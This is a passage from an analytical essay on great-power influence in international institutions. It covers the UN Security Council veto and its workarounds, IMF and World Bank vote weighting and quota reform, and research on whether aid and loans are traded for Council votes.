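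Smaller states objected, particularly to a veto over peaceful settlement. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy.

The historical claim that the great powers would not have joined without the veto is convincing. All five are still members after eighty years, while Germany, Japan and Italy left the League of Nations. But nobody knows how much of the veto the great powers would have given up, because the smaller states never tested their threat to stay out. The sponsoring governments argued that they could not be expected to accept a duty to act on a decision they had disagreed with. This is a good reason for a veto over military enforcement, but a weak one for a veto over a membership application, a panel of experts or an appeal for a ceasefire.

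Defenders also credit the veto with preventing war between the great powers. The permanent members have avoided a full-scale war with one another since 1945, but nuclear weapons could explain that just as well. The Korean War provides somewhat better evidence. In the summer of 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the government on Taiwan held China's seat, so it was not there to veto military help for South Korea. The Council recommended that help and put it under an American command with the UN flag. By the end of the year, that command was fighting troops from mainland China, and Soviet pilots were secretly flying against it. The United States would probably have fought in Korea without the Council's support, but a Soviet veto would have kept the UN out of the war.

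The defence is therefore strongest when limited to the claim that the veto stops the Council from taking one great power's side in a war against another. The veto doesn't stop the powers from using force themselves, as NATO's members did in 1999, Russia did in Ukraine in 2022, and the United States did with Israel against Iran in February 2026. Most recent vetoes had little to do with the risk of war between great powers. For example, Russia used its veto in a dispute over the length of an aid mandate in Syria, which no country was going to fight it over.

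Russia also defends the veto by arguing that it forces members to compromise. The 2022 vote on the Syrian aid system supports this argument, because a shorter renewal followed the veto. But Russia vetoed another renewal in 2023, and the Council never revived the system.

### Ways round the veto

Abolishing or narrowing the veto would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Reformers have therefore looked for voluntary limits. In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. 107 states support the idea, but France is the only permanent member that does. Britain and France have also joined 128 other states in a broader code of conduct. Neither had used its veto for decades, so they gave up little by making these pledges.

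Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule, and the United States, Britain and France co-sponsored it two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The vetoing state may speak first but doesn't have to explain itself. Security Council Report notes that, through the end of 2025, every such state had chosen to speak.

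The debates do not reverse anything. When the Assembly discussed the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, its president conceded that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). García's *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (2026) reports that the Assembly took no new decision on Western Sahara when it discussed the territory on 10 November, though Latvia explained that its vote for the American draft did not imply recognition of Moroccan sovereignty.

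There is also no sign that the prospect of a debate deters vetoes. The library lists 17 vetoed drafts in the 41 months after the rule began and 8 in the 41 months before it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably explain much of the increase, and there might have been more vetoes without the debates. But a government willing to veto a ceasefire during a war has already accepted a great deal of public criticism, so a debate probably won't deter it.

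An older procedure, Uniting for Peace, goes further by letting the Assembly recommend measures when a veto stops the Council from acting. The Assembly created it in November 1950, after the Soviet Union had returned to the Council and blocked further action on Korea. Any nine Council members can refer the matter to an emergency session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral because it is procedural. The Assembly can also call such a session itself. In either case, it needs a two-thirds majority to recommend measures, which may include armed force but are not binding.

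The Council has made eight such referrals, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly has invoked the procedure five times. The Assembly has recommended force only once, for Korea in 1951. Some recommendations have led to lasting institutions. In November 2022 the Assembly called for a register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate organization, set one up six months later. The Assembly can take some of these steps without an emergency session. In 2016 it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, where Russian vetoes had blocked the Council.

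Two crises in the autumn of 1956 show how much the outcome after a veto depends on outside pressure. Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions on the attack on Egypt, and days later the Soviet Union vetoed one on its intervention in Hungary. The Council referred both crises to the General Assembly, which called for the foreign troops to leave. Britain and France withdrew within weeks, largely because the United States had put pressure on their currencies and oil supplies. The Assembly sent the first UN peacekeeping force to replace them. No state was willing to put comparable pressure on the Soviet Union, and its troops stayed in Hungary.

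## Weighted votes at the IMF and World Bank

The United States has a veto at the IMF only because of its share of the votes. The treaty does not mention the veto, which would disappear if that share fell below 15 percent. The distribution of votes therefore matters more to the United States than to any other member.

### From money to votes

Each IMF member pays in a sum called its quota. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, each worth about $1.42 in 2016. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502 percent of all votes.

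The American quota is about 83 billion SDRs, which gives the United States about 830,000 votes. Tuvalu has the smallest quota, 2.5 million SDRs, which gives it 25 votes. Each member also gets roughly 1,450 basic votes. As a result, the United States has only about 560 times as many votes as Tuvalu, though its quota is about 33,000 times as large. Basic votes greatly increase the smallest members' share of the vote while only slightly reducing that of the largest.

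The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), has a similar system. Members get one vote per share of its capital, plus basic votes that together make up 5.55 percent of all votes.

| Member | Share of IMF quotas | Share of IMF votes | Share of IBRD votes (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 16.5% | 16% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 6.1% | 7% |
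| China | 6.4% | 6.1% | 6% |
| Germany | 5.6% | 5.3% | 4% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3% |

The Bank's other arms count votes separately. The World Bank's *United States* gives the American share of votes as 9.56 percent in the International Development Association (IDA), which finances the poorest countries, and 16.96 percent in the International Finance Corporation, which invests in private companies.

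### The quota formula

The IMF has a formula for what each member's quota ought to be. It uses four measures, each expressed as a share of the world total:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. The mixture is odd because a quota determines both how much a member pays in and how many votes it has, and also guides how much it can borrow. A country with volatile receipts is more likely to need a loan, but that is a strange reason to give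 it more votes on loans to other countries.

The exponent of 0.95 is the compression factor, which narrows the gap between large and small members. If one country's weighted share is 1,000 times another's, compression reduces the ratio to about 708. The IMF then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

These results only guide negotiations. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, note that officials in 1944 chose variables and weights to fit quota shares that the major economies had already settled politically. Since then, most of the new money in quota increases has gone to members in proportion to their existing quotas, which leaves their shares unchanged.

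If the IMF applied today's formula to all quotas, China's share of the votes would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent and the American share would fall to 13.99 percent, too low for a veto. The formula's other effects make it hard to defend as a measure of fairness. Luxembourg, with about 700,000 people, would gain slightly more than Indonesia, with more than 280 million, probably because so many international payments pass through Luxembourg's banks and funds. Developing countries other than China would together lose a quarter of a percentage point, and the poorest quarter of members would lose 0.59 points.

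### Which decisions need which majority

The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) describes three thresholds. The table adds who could block a decision at each.

| Votes needed | Examples | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes cast | Individual loans and most daily business | No member alone |
| 70 percent of all votes | The interest rate on IMF loans | Developing countries together, with about 40 percent |
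| 85 percent of all votes | Changes to quotas, the treaty or the number of directors | The United States alone, or the larger European members together |

Treaty amendments also need the support of three-fifths of the members.

The 85 percent rule protects the American share because it applies to changes in the shares themselves. The United States can block a new distribution of quotas, and it can also block a treaty amendment that would lower the threshold. The economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, quoted by Colodenco and colleagues, says that "veto power is used to protect veto power." The Center for Global Development's *IMF Reform Proposals* points out that no quota can be reduced, so rebalancing has to be part of an overall increase in which some members get more than others. That increase also needs 85 percent of the vote.

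Members have also changed a voting threshold to preserve the American veto. Amendments to the IBRD's treaty needed four-fifths of the votes until 1989, when the members raised the requirement to 85 percent as the American share was slipping below 20 percent. A capital increase at the IBRD needs only three-quarters of the votes, so the United States cannot block one alone.

Colodenco and colleagues want developing countries to have more say, but they consider a reform politically feasible only if the United States and Europe keep their blocking power and China does not gain any. They are probably right about the politics, but this means that even sympathetic reformers start from the veto and work out the formula afterwards. One of their proposals would raise the weight of GDP in the formula to 85 percent and drop openness and reserves.

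Basic votes are subject to the same limit. They made up 11.3 percent of the total when the IMF began, rose to about 16 percent in the late 1950s as new members joined, and fell to 2 percent before a 2008 reform raised them again. In a statement published by the Bretton Woods Project (2023), which monitors the two institutions, campaigners ask for at least 20 percent, the proportion at the Asian Development Bank. With present quotas, a return to 11.3 percent would leave the United States with about 15.5 percent of the votes and its veto. It would lose the veto if basic votes rose to a little above 14 percent of the total, and at 20 percent it would hold about 14 percent of the votes.

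### The reform of 2010

IMF members agreed in December 2010 to double total quotas, from about 238.5 billion to 477 billion SDRs, and to shift more than 6 percent of quota shares to fast-growing and underrepresented countries. They also agreed to elect all the executive directors, ending the right of the five largest members to appoint their own. The advanced European economies promised to give up two seats on the board.

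The new quotas needed the consent of members holding 70 percent of the total, which other members could have reached without the United States. But the package tied the quotas to the amendment on electing directors, which needed 85 percent of the votes. This link protected the American share, which would have fallen below 10 percent if the other quotas had doubled while the United States withheld its consent and kept its old quota.

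The American government supported the reform and had promoted parts of it. But it could not accept the new quota without authorization from Congress, which the Obama administration requested in successive budgets. The Congressional Research Service explained that the United States would keep its veto and that its total financial commitment would not rise, because money would move into its quota from a supplementary IMF fund. Opponents replied that the IMF had found other ways to raise money in crises. They also doubted that emerging economies supported the norms of the existing institutions.

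Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* lists 149 members, with 94.04 percent of the votes, as having accepted by 21 January. Without the American 16.74 percent, the total would have been 77.3 percent. Even if every other member had accepted, the total would have fallen short of the required 85 percent.

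The reform raised China's share of the votes from 3.8 percent to 6.1 percent and cost the United States about a quarter of a percentage point. The five-year delay was out of proportion to that loss, and it is hard to read as a strategy because the administration wanted the reform. Congress, which had little interest in the IMF, happened to control the decisive vote. This was not capture, since the IMF made no decision against its mandate, but for five years the organization could not carry out a reform that nearly all its members had accepted.

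### The reviews since

The IMF has to review its quotas at least every five years. The fifteenth review ended in 2020 without an increase. In December 2023, members with 92.86 percent of the votes approved the outcome of the sixteenth, according to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023). That outcome raises every quota by 50 percent, so no member's share changes.

Even this increase has not taken effect. It needs the consent of members with 85 percent of quotas, and the Bretton Woods Project (2026) reported in April that the United States had still not ratified it. The increase avoids a dispute about power because it leaves members' shares unchanged, but it still needs approval from Congress.

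At the end of the sixteenth review, members asked the Executive Board to find ways to realign quota shares, including through a new formula, by June 2025. The board missed that date. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) called the replacement, a set of principles due in spring 2026, a downgrade, and the published text supports that view. The Diriyah Guiding Principles, published in April (IMF 2026), record that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own criteria and have agreed to work on a new one. The principles contain no weights or target shares, and they call for "avoiding excessive change" in any member's quota share in a single review. China's share is 8.2 percentage points below its calculated share, so closing the gap under that principle would probably take several reviews, at about five years each.

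Ministers on the committee that advises the IMF's governors met in Bangkok on 16 and 17 October 2026. They called on members to finish approving the 2023 increase and to discuss the seventeenth review on the basis of the Diriyah principles. There was still no new formula, and Pan Gongsheng, governor of China's central bank, urged members to agree on one soon and to set a clear timetable, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*, a Chinese account of the meeting.

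The BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, had proposed a formula of their own in July 2025. It would use GDP, purchasing power and the relative value of currencies. VOV World reported that this was the group's first joint position on the subject. The ten countries that were full members at the time together have almost 17 percent of the IMF's votes. They could now block a formula they disliked, but they would need another 68 percent to pass their own.

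The World Bank has moved no faster. It reviews its shareholdings every five years using a separate formula based mainly on GDP, with some credit for contributions to IDA. In April 2026 its ministerial committee "acknowledged" the report on the 2025 review. *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2026), a statement by the G-24 coalition of developing countries, already refers to the review due in 2030.

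### Country groups and uncounted votes

The IMF's 191 members share 25 executive directors, most of whom vote for a whole group of countries. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists a group that included Belgium with 65,571 votes, Israel with 20,673, Moldova with 3,189 and Armenia with 2,752. A director cannot split a group's votes, so if Armenia opposed a loan that its director supported, Armenia's votes would still count in favour.

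This is how some small European countries get the extra power that Leech and Leech found. A richer or stronger country often speaks for poorer members, as Nordquist and Christoph (2024) show. In 2012, eight of the 24 directors came from advanced European economies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Mixed groups can also help borrowers. A director whose group includes both lenders and borrowers has to hear from both, and a dissatisfied country can leave for a group that offers it a bigger role, as some have. A Belgian director who argues for Moldova brings far more votes to the discussion than Moldova has. Whether this makes up for the loss of an independent vote depends on how often Belgium and Moldova want the same thing, which a table of votes cannot show.

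Directors rarely count these blocks because they usually decide by consensus. Advanced economies hold about 60 percent of the IMF's votes, so when they agree, everyone in the room knows that the proposal would pass. Consensus softens this advantage if the chair keeps looking for wider support and a director with 2 percent of the votes can win a change in the text. If that director instead stays silent because a vote would be hopeless, consensus hides the advantage, and the record looks much the same.

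### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China proposed its own development bank in 2013, while the IMF reform still needed approval from the US Congress. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in Beijing on 16 January 2016, ten days before the IMF amendment took effect. Frustration over the delay was probably one motive, but China also had large savings to invest and construction firms looking for work abroad.

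The voting system China designed for the AIIB is no more equal than those of the IMF and the World Bank. China has about 26.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions, including changes to the treaty, the bank's capital and the make-up of its board, need 75 percent of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the members. China can therefore block these decisions with about 1.5 points to spare, almost exactly the margin the United States has at the IMF. On decisions that need only a simple majority, China starts with a much larger share of the votes than the United States has at the IMF or the World Bank.

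The AIIB gives small members somewhat more weight, since basic votes make up 12 percent of the total. Chinese officials said in 2015 that China's voting share might fall as more countries joined. The bank has grown from 57 founding members to about 110, but China's share has hardly changed. The United States and Japan, the two economies that could have diluted it most, never joined.

The comparison is awkward for both countries. The United States cannot easily object on principle to China's blocking share, and China seems to object less to the IMF veto itself than to the United States holding it. Many smaller states still gained an outside option, whatever their share of the votes, because they can now borrow from either bank.

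### The case for weighting

The IMF lends money that its members have paid in. Advanced economies make up about a fifth of the membership, so if each state had one vote, the likely borrowers could approve loans to themselves, on their own terms, mostly with other members' money. Creditors would then pay in less or lend through some other body, leaving borrowers with more votes over a smaller fund.

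This is a good argument for giving creditors a secure majority on lending, which they have. It is a much weaker argument for the American veto, which does not apply to individual loans. A creditor worried about bad loans does not obviously need the power to block changes to other members' shares.

Critics also point out that the weights no longer match the money members can provide or the size of their economies. China produces more than 18 percent of world output at purchasing power parity and has 6.08 percent of the votes, while Japan produces 3.5 percent and has 6.14 percent. China might well contribute more if it got more votes in return. If votes should follow the capacity to lend, they should be realigned, and the members who rely most on that argument to defend weighted voting would lose voting share.

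The harder objection to giving borrowers more votes regardless of wealth is that creditors would leave. Some evidence suggests that creditors tolerate more equality than the IMF offers. The Asian Development Bank distributes 20 percent of its votes equally and still attracts capital from the United States and Japan, its joint largest shareholders. The United States has given more to IDA over the fund's lifetime than any other donor, with less than a tenth of the votes. But a small share of the votes is easier for IDA's donors to accept because they negotiate its policies among themselves every three years, when they decide how much to contribute, and can give less if they dislike the result.

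## Aid and loans for temporary members of the Security Council

The United States and its allies have the largest say over IMF and World Bank loans that many poor countries want. Each year a few of those countries join the Security Council, where the United States wants their votes. Researchers have studied in great detail whether loans are traded for votes, largely because the Council's calendar makes this easy to test.

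Every year the General Assembly elects five temporary members of the Security Council. They serve two-year terms starting on 1 January and cannot be re-elected immediately, so everyone knows in advance when a member will lose its vote. A small country's opinion of Iraq may matter to Washington only while that country has a vote on the Council. Little else about the country changes when it joins or leaves, so economists treat a seat as a natural experiment, although seats are not assigned at random.

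Under the voting rules, a temporary member rarely decides the outcome. But a government that wants to use force also wants approval for it. *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, by Dreher, Lang and colleagues, cites research in which a unanimous resolution raised American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. If so, a government has some reason to buy votes even when the resolution would pass without them.

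### American and UN aid

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, ran the first large test. They wanted to tell vote trading apart from two more innocent explanations: that a seat draws attention to a country's needs, and that a country on the rise wins both seats and aid. They collected figures on American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, which gave them 5,425 observations, each of one country in one year. About 6 percent of these were years on the Council. They did the same for aid from UN agencies from 1960 to 2001. In simplified form, their main regression is:

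ln(aid) = β × member + country effect + year effect + regional trend + controls

"Member" is 1 if the country has a seat that year and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes whatever stays constant about a country, so the regression compares Ghana on the Council with Ghana off it, not with Peru. The year effect removes changes in aid that affect every country at once. Without these two effects, β is 1.53, which would mean that members get more than four times as much American aid as other countries. With them, it is 0.47, or 59 percent more aid. The equivalent figure for UN aid is 8 percent.

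Both of these well-known figures are fairly uncertain. The American figure is significant only at the 10 percent level, which means that if a seat had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero up to one time in ten. The UN figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Kuziemko and Werker got clearer results when they separated quiet years from years of diplomatic crisis, sorting them into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the quietest years, a seat brought essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest, American aid was about 170 percent higher than usual and UN aid 53 percent higher. A typical member could expect an extra $16 million from the United States, or $45 million in an important year. This pattern is good evidence because countries start campaigning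 for a seat years ahead and can't know what will happen during their term. Cameroon and Angola, for example, happened to be on the Council when the United States wanted support for invading Iraq in 2003.

The 170 percent figure depends heavily on how Kuziemko and Werker treated years without aid. Zero has no logarithm, so they entered those years as $1, which made going from no aid to a modest programme count as an enormous proportional increase. When they dropped those years, the effect in important years fell to 40 percent for American aid and 14 percent for UN aid. Members in quiet years then appeared to get about 40 percent less American aid than usual, which vote trading does not obviously explain. But dropping the years without aid also excludes any country that got its first aid because of its seat, so the smaller figures may be too low.

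The timing is also informative. These are the estimated differences from a country's aid in other years:

| Year | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after leaving | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% | +4% |

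UN aid rises later than American aid, probably because the UN figures record money paid out while the American figures record commitments. Many of the single-year estimates are imprecise, and American aid shows a clear increase only in the second year on the Council. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect if the seat caused the increases.

Kuziemko and Werker then looked at five UN agencies separately and found a clear effect only at UNICEF, the children's fund, whose aid to council members rose by 63 percent in important years. Every head of UNICEF until then had been American. In 1995 Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed ending or greatly cutting American funding for every UN organization except UNICEF. Kuziemko and Werker infer that the United States used the agency as a second channel for rewards.

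That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Kuziemko and Werker had fifteen estimates, one for each of five agencies in each of three groups of years, and one was significant at the 5 percent level, which is about what chance would produce. Donors can also earmark their contributions to UN agencies for particular projects, so the United States may have been steering its own money through UNICEF. Kuziemko and Werker warn against reading the result as abuse of other donors' funds.

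### IMF programmes and World Bank projects

The IMF is a more serious case because its loans come from money that all its members have paid in. In *Global Horse Trading*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) studied 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary members of the Council were in an IMF programme 34 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other countries. Among low- and middle-income countries, the gap was more than 10 percentage points. When they compared each country only with itself, the gap was 4.2 points. The effect held under many different combinations of controls, including debt payments, investment and past borrowing.

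The effect also disappeared where trading loans for votes would have made little sense. During the Cold War, it was absent among NATO members, which would have voted with the United States anyway, and among Warsaw Pact members, which would not have done so for a loan. It was also absent in the Middle East and North Africa, where votes on Israel would have been expensive to buy and several governments had oil money.

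Two other results fit the idea of buying votes less well. Council members did not get larger loans than other borrowers, and when Dreher and colleagues repeated Kuziemko and Werker's test for important years, they found no significant difference between those years and others. So the IMF's major shareholders do not seem to have been paying for particular votes in a crisis. Dreher and colleagues think these shareholders prefer every temporary member to owe them a favour in case they need one. This explanation is plausible but would be hard to disprove.

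Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found in *Development aid and international politics* that temporary members also got more World Bank projects than other countries between 1970 and 2004, but not larger loans.

A government with a seat may apply for loans more often, and these studies can't show whether the government or the lender initiated the extra loans. More lending therefore doesn't in itself show that an organization departed from its standards. The number of conditions on a loan is better evidence. In a small sample of 206 letters in which borrowers set out their commitments to the IMF, Council members had an average of 17 conditions, compared with 21 for other countries.

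*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) repeated the test with the IMF's own records of 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. Council members had about two and a half fewer conditions, from an average of about eight, a reduction of roughly 30 percent. The totals are lower than in the earlier sample because conditions were counted differently. The reduction was clearest for steps a government must take before the first payment and for targets it must meet to get later ones. It was weaker for "structural benchmarks", such as passing a banking law, which the IMF enforces more loosely. Members therefore seem to have avoided the conditions most likely to delay payment. However, a count doesn't measure how harsh each condition is, and one demand to halve a budget deficit could hurt more than five small demands.

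### Rewards for voting with the United States

All these studies compare members with non-members, and none of them looks at how the members voted. If the United States was buying votes, it had no reason to pay members who voted against it. In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher and colleagues checked this by collecting every recorded vote on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015, including 230 that a permanent member vetoed and 41 that got too few votes. They then separated members that agreed with the United States on every vote in a year from members that disagreed at least once. The comparison with non-members, for 1960 to 2015, came out like this:

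| | All temporary members | Always agreed with the United States | Disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aid | +18% | +42% | +1% |
| IMF loans | +7% | +51% | −20% |
| World Bank loans | +30% | +51% | +16% |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero, nor is the 7 percent for IMF loans to members in general. The gap between the two groups of members is statistically significant for American aid and IMF loans but not for World Bank loans. The IMF percentages also do not separate larger loans from more frequent ones, since countries were in a programme in only about a third of the years.

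In the table, membership alone is associated with an 18 percent rise in American aid, far below Kuziemko and Werker's 59 percent, and the estimate is again significant only at the 10 percent level. The later study is only a partial check on the earlier one, because it covers different years and measures aid differently. Still, 59 percent is probably not the best single estimate of the value of a seat.

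In the same study, Dreher and colleagues ask why the United States would reward some countries with its own aid and others through the IMF or World Bank. American voters and members of Congress can see bilateral aid and may object if it goes to a government they dislike. They know much less about how the IMF decides on loans, and a president can say that its staff or other members were responsible. Dreher and colleagues call this explanation the "dirty-work" hypothesis, after a phrase used by economist Roland Vaubel. It predicts that friendly countries get American aid for their votes while unfriendly ones get multilateral loans.

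The results fit the prediction closely. Dreher and colleagues first treated a country as friendly if it had received any American aid in the years before its term. Friendly countries that always voted with the United States got more American aid and no significant increase in loans. Countries outside that group got no more American aid, but their IMF loans rose by more than 200 percent and their World Bank loans by more than 150 percent. The pattern was similar when the researchers defined friendliness as voting with the United States in the General Assembly. They found no such link at the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States does not belong, or at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where American influence is weaker.

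The individual cases are less convincing than the statistics. Tanzania joined the Council in 1975 and signed an IMF loan that year with notably weak conditions. Earlier papers by some of the same researchers use this as an example of political lending by the IMF, though the IMF says the oil crisis was the reason. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* instead treats Tanzania as a friendly country and emphasizes that American aid rose from $38 million to $116 million while the IMF loan was small. Tanzania is weak evidence for either account because it has been used to illustrate both.

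No one directly measures whether the loans were hidden from voters, either. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, opens with Russia in the 1990s. American aid fell from $2.5 billion in 1994 to about half a billion a year from 1996 to 1998, after objections at home, while the IMF approved loans of $6 billion, then more than $10 billion, then $18 billion. But President Clinton publicly said he strongly supported one of these loans, so he was hardly concealing it. The IMF offered him money that Congress did not have to approve. An administration could use the IMF for that reason even if every voter knew about the loans.

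States other than the United States also seem to reward votes. The 2018 version reports similar results for France and Britain but none for China and Russia. A book by Vreeland and Dreher (2014) adds Japan and Germany to the countries that do favours for temporary members.

### Yemen in 1990

On 29 November 1990 the Council voted to authorize force against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in August. Yemen, the only Arab member at the time, voted against the resolution, as did Cuba, but it passed easily. According to *Global Horse Trading*, the American Secretary of State, James Baker, passed the Yemeni ambassador a note calling Yemen's vote "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". In the version in Naked Capitalism's *Dirty Work* (2018), Baker made the remark to colleagues. In both accounts, the United States then cut its $70 million in aid to Yemen. Yemen went six years without an IMF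 programme, although it badly needed one.

The cut in aid to Yemen is clear, but the IMF's role is harder to judge. Yemen had only just formed from two states, and it fought a civil war in 1994. Either the unification or the war could have delayed a loan. Cuba had less to lose because it had left the IMF in 1964 and got no American aid.

China could have vetoed the resolution but abstained in the same vote. Henry Gonzalez, a member of the House of Representatives, said the administration unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China immediately afterwards.

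The United States probably punished Yemen to warn later members, since the vote was already over and it had not needed Yemen's support to win. But Yemen's case seems to have been unusual. In the voting study, members that disagreed with the United States at least once got about as much American aid as they would have without a seat. Most of them missed a bonus but kept their ordinary aid. The Gulf War was an exceptional crisis, and a single dissent in the table could be over something much less important to the United States than Kuwait.

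### Other explanations

Africa has three of the ten temporary seats, Asia and Latin America two each, Eastern Europe one, and Western Europe and a few similar countries two. Regional groups usually agree on their candidates in advance, and only about a fifth of elections are contested. African countries mostly take turns, while Brazil and Japan win far more often than their neighbours. Dreher and colleagues report that countries that send more peacekeepers and pay more of the UN's budget are more likely to serve, and that economic conditions do not predict when a country serves.

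Giving aid may also affect who is elected. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, finds that states that give more aid are more likely to win a seat. This finding mainly concerns donors, while the studies of aid and loans mainly concern recipients, though some countries, such as Turkey, have been both. A factor that helps a country win a seat could explain the pattern in Kuziemko and Werker's table only if it also raised the aid the country receives in the year of election and lowered it two or three years later.

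A political change at home is a more serious possibility. Uzonyi (2025) argues in *Regional Group Democracy and Election to the United Nations Security Council* that earlier researchers found few patterns in Council elections because they looked at states in isolation instead of comparing them with others in their region. A country that became more democratic than its neighbours might attract both votes and aid. But Kuziemko and Werker's estimates hardly changed when they controlled for democracy, and a country doesn't normally stop being democratic when its term ends.

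Extra attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. The fall in aid after a country leaves the Council counts against the idea that donors gave more because they had learned about its needs, since they should still know about them afterwards. But the country also loses access when it leaves. A temporary member's ambassador meets American diplomats almost daily for two years and then stops, so the country's ability to lobby for aid would rise and fall on the same dates as its vote.

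The voting study deals with this better, because members that opposed the United States had the same access and got no significant increase. But governments choose how they vote. A new pro-American president might both support the United States on the Council and get more aid for unrelated reasons. Dreher and colleagues control for how each country voted in the General Assembly the year before, but this would miss a very recent change. They concede that they cannot rule out such hidden causes.

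Even if aid or a loan was meant as payment for a vote, it may not have changed that vote. Nobody can observe how a member would have voted without the money. The voting record also leaves out drafts that their sponsors dropped, such as the proposed resolution on invading Iraq in 2003. Most resolutions pass unanimously, so a loan could reward a government for what it was going to do anyway, or keep it friendly in case a more contested vote came up. Annual figures cannot show whether the vote or the loan came first within a year.

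A government that reversed its position under pressure would be better evidence, which is why the story about Zimbabwe is so popular. But its source is an article the journalist John Pilger wrote a decade later, and the dates don't fit the usual version. Zimbabwe voted against the United States in April 1991, while *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2006) dates its IMF loan to 1992, after nearly ten years without one. The IMF had no payments to withhold at the time of the vote. At most, someone may have threatened tougher terms on a loan still under negotiation.

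The evidence is therefore better for capture of the IMF than of the Security Council. The United States gives aid from its own money, and the Council's decision to drive Iraq out of Kuwait was within its mandate even if some of the votes were bought. The IMF, however, has no mandate to reward Council votes. If it sets easier loan conditions for a borrower because that borrower has a seat, it departs from its own standards to the benefit of its largest shareholders, even if the borrower would have voted the same way without them.

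### What the money did for the recipients

Members that got extra money did not necessarily benefit. In 2010 the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith reported that countries elected to the Council later had slower growth, less democracy and less press freedom than comparable countries that were not elected. They blamed the aid, reasoning that a government that earns money through its foreign policy has less need to please its own people. Omar Bashir and Darren Lim disputed this in a reply, *Misplaced Blame*, and the argument is not settled.

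Softer loan conditions are just as hard to judge. If the IMF's usual austerity demands damage growth, as much research suggests, avoiding some of them helps both the government and its citizens. But if the demands mainly stop governments from wasting the money, softer conditions leave citizens repaying a loan that did them little good. The World Bank's project ratings give some reason to think that political lending does most harm in countries already in trouble. On average, projects in Council members were rated no worse than others, but poor ratings were more common when the member had a lot of short-term debt.

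Dreher and colleagues also suggest, more generously, that the favours are a form of redistribution from rich countries to poor ones, since most countries eventually get a turn on the Council. This argument is strongest for Africa, where the seats rotate. But when they wrote, the Dominican Republic had tried repeatedly for a seat and never won one.

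## Political alignment with the United States and the terms of IMF loans

A temporary seat on the Security Council makes a small country useful to the United States for two years, but Egypt, Russia and Mexico have mattered to American governments for decades. If the United States can get easier terms on IMF loans for countries it cares about, borrowers like these should benefit most. This is harder to test than the effect of a Council seat, because a country's importance to the United States has no start date and researchers disagree about how to measure it.

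### From request to waiver

The IMF can't negotiate a loan until a government asks for one, and the whole process can take six months or more. A large shareholder can step in at each stage:

| Stage | What happens | What a large shareholder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The government asks for a loan | Encourage the request and promise support |
| Negotiation | IMF staff visit the country and agree on conditions | Press the staff, or join the talks |
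| Proposal | The managing director decides what to put to the Executive Board | Settle the terms with management in advance |
| Approval | The Board approves the loan, almost always unanimously | Win over other directors |
| Reviews | The IMF pays in instalments after checking the conditions | Press for a waiver when the borrower misses a target |

Most executive directors have little influence on a loan before it reaches the Board. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, explains that they don't join the missions that negotiate loans unless they represent the borrower. They also never see the confidential briefs that set out how far negotiators can concede. By the time the Board meets, directors can't amend the loan because the borrower has already agreed to the terms.

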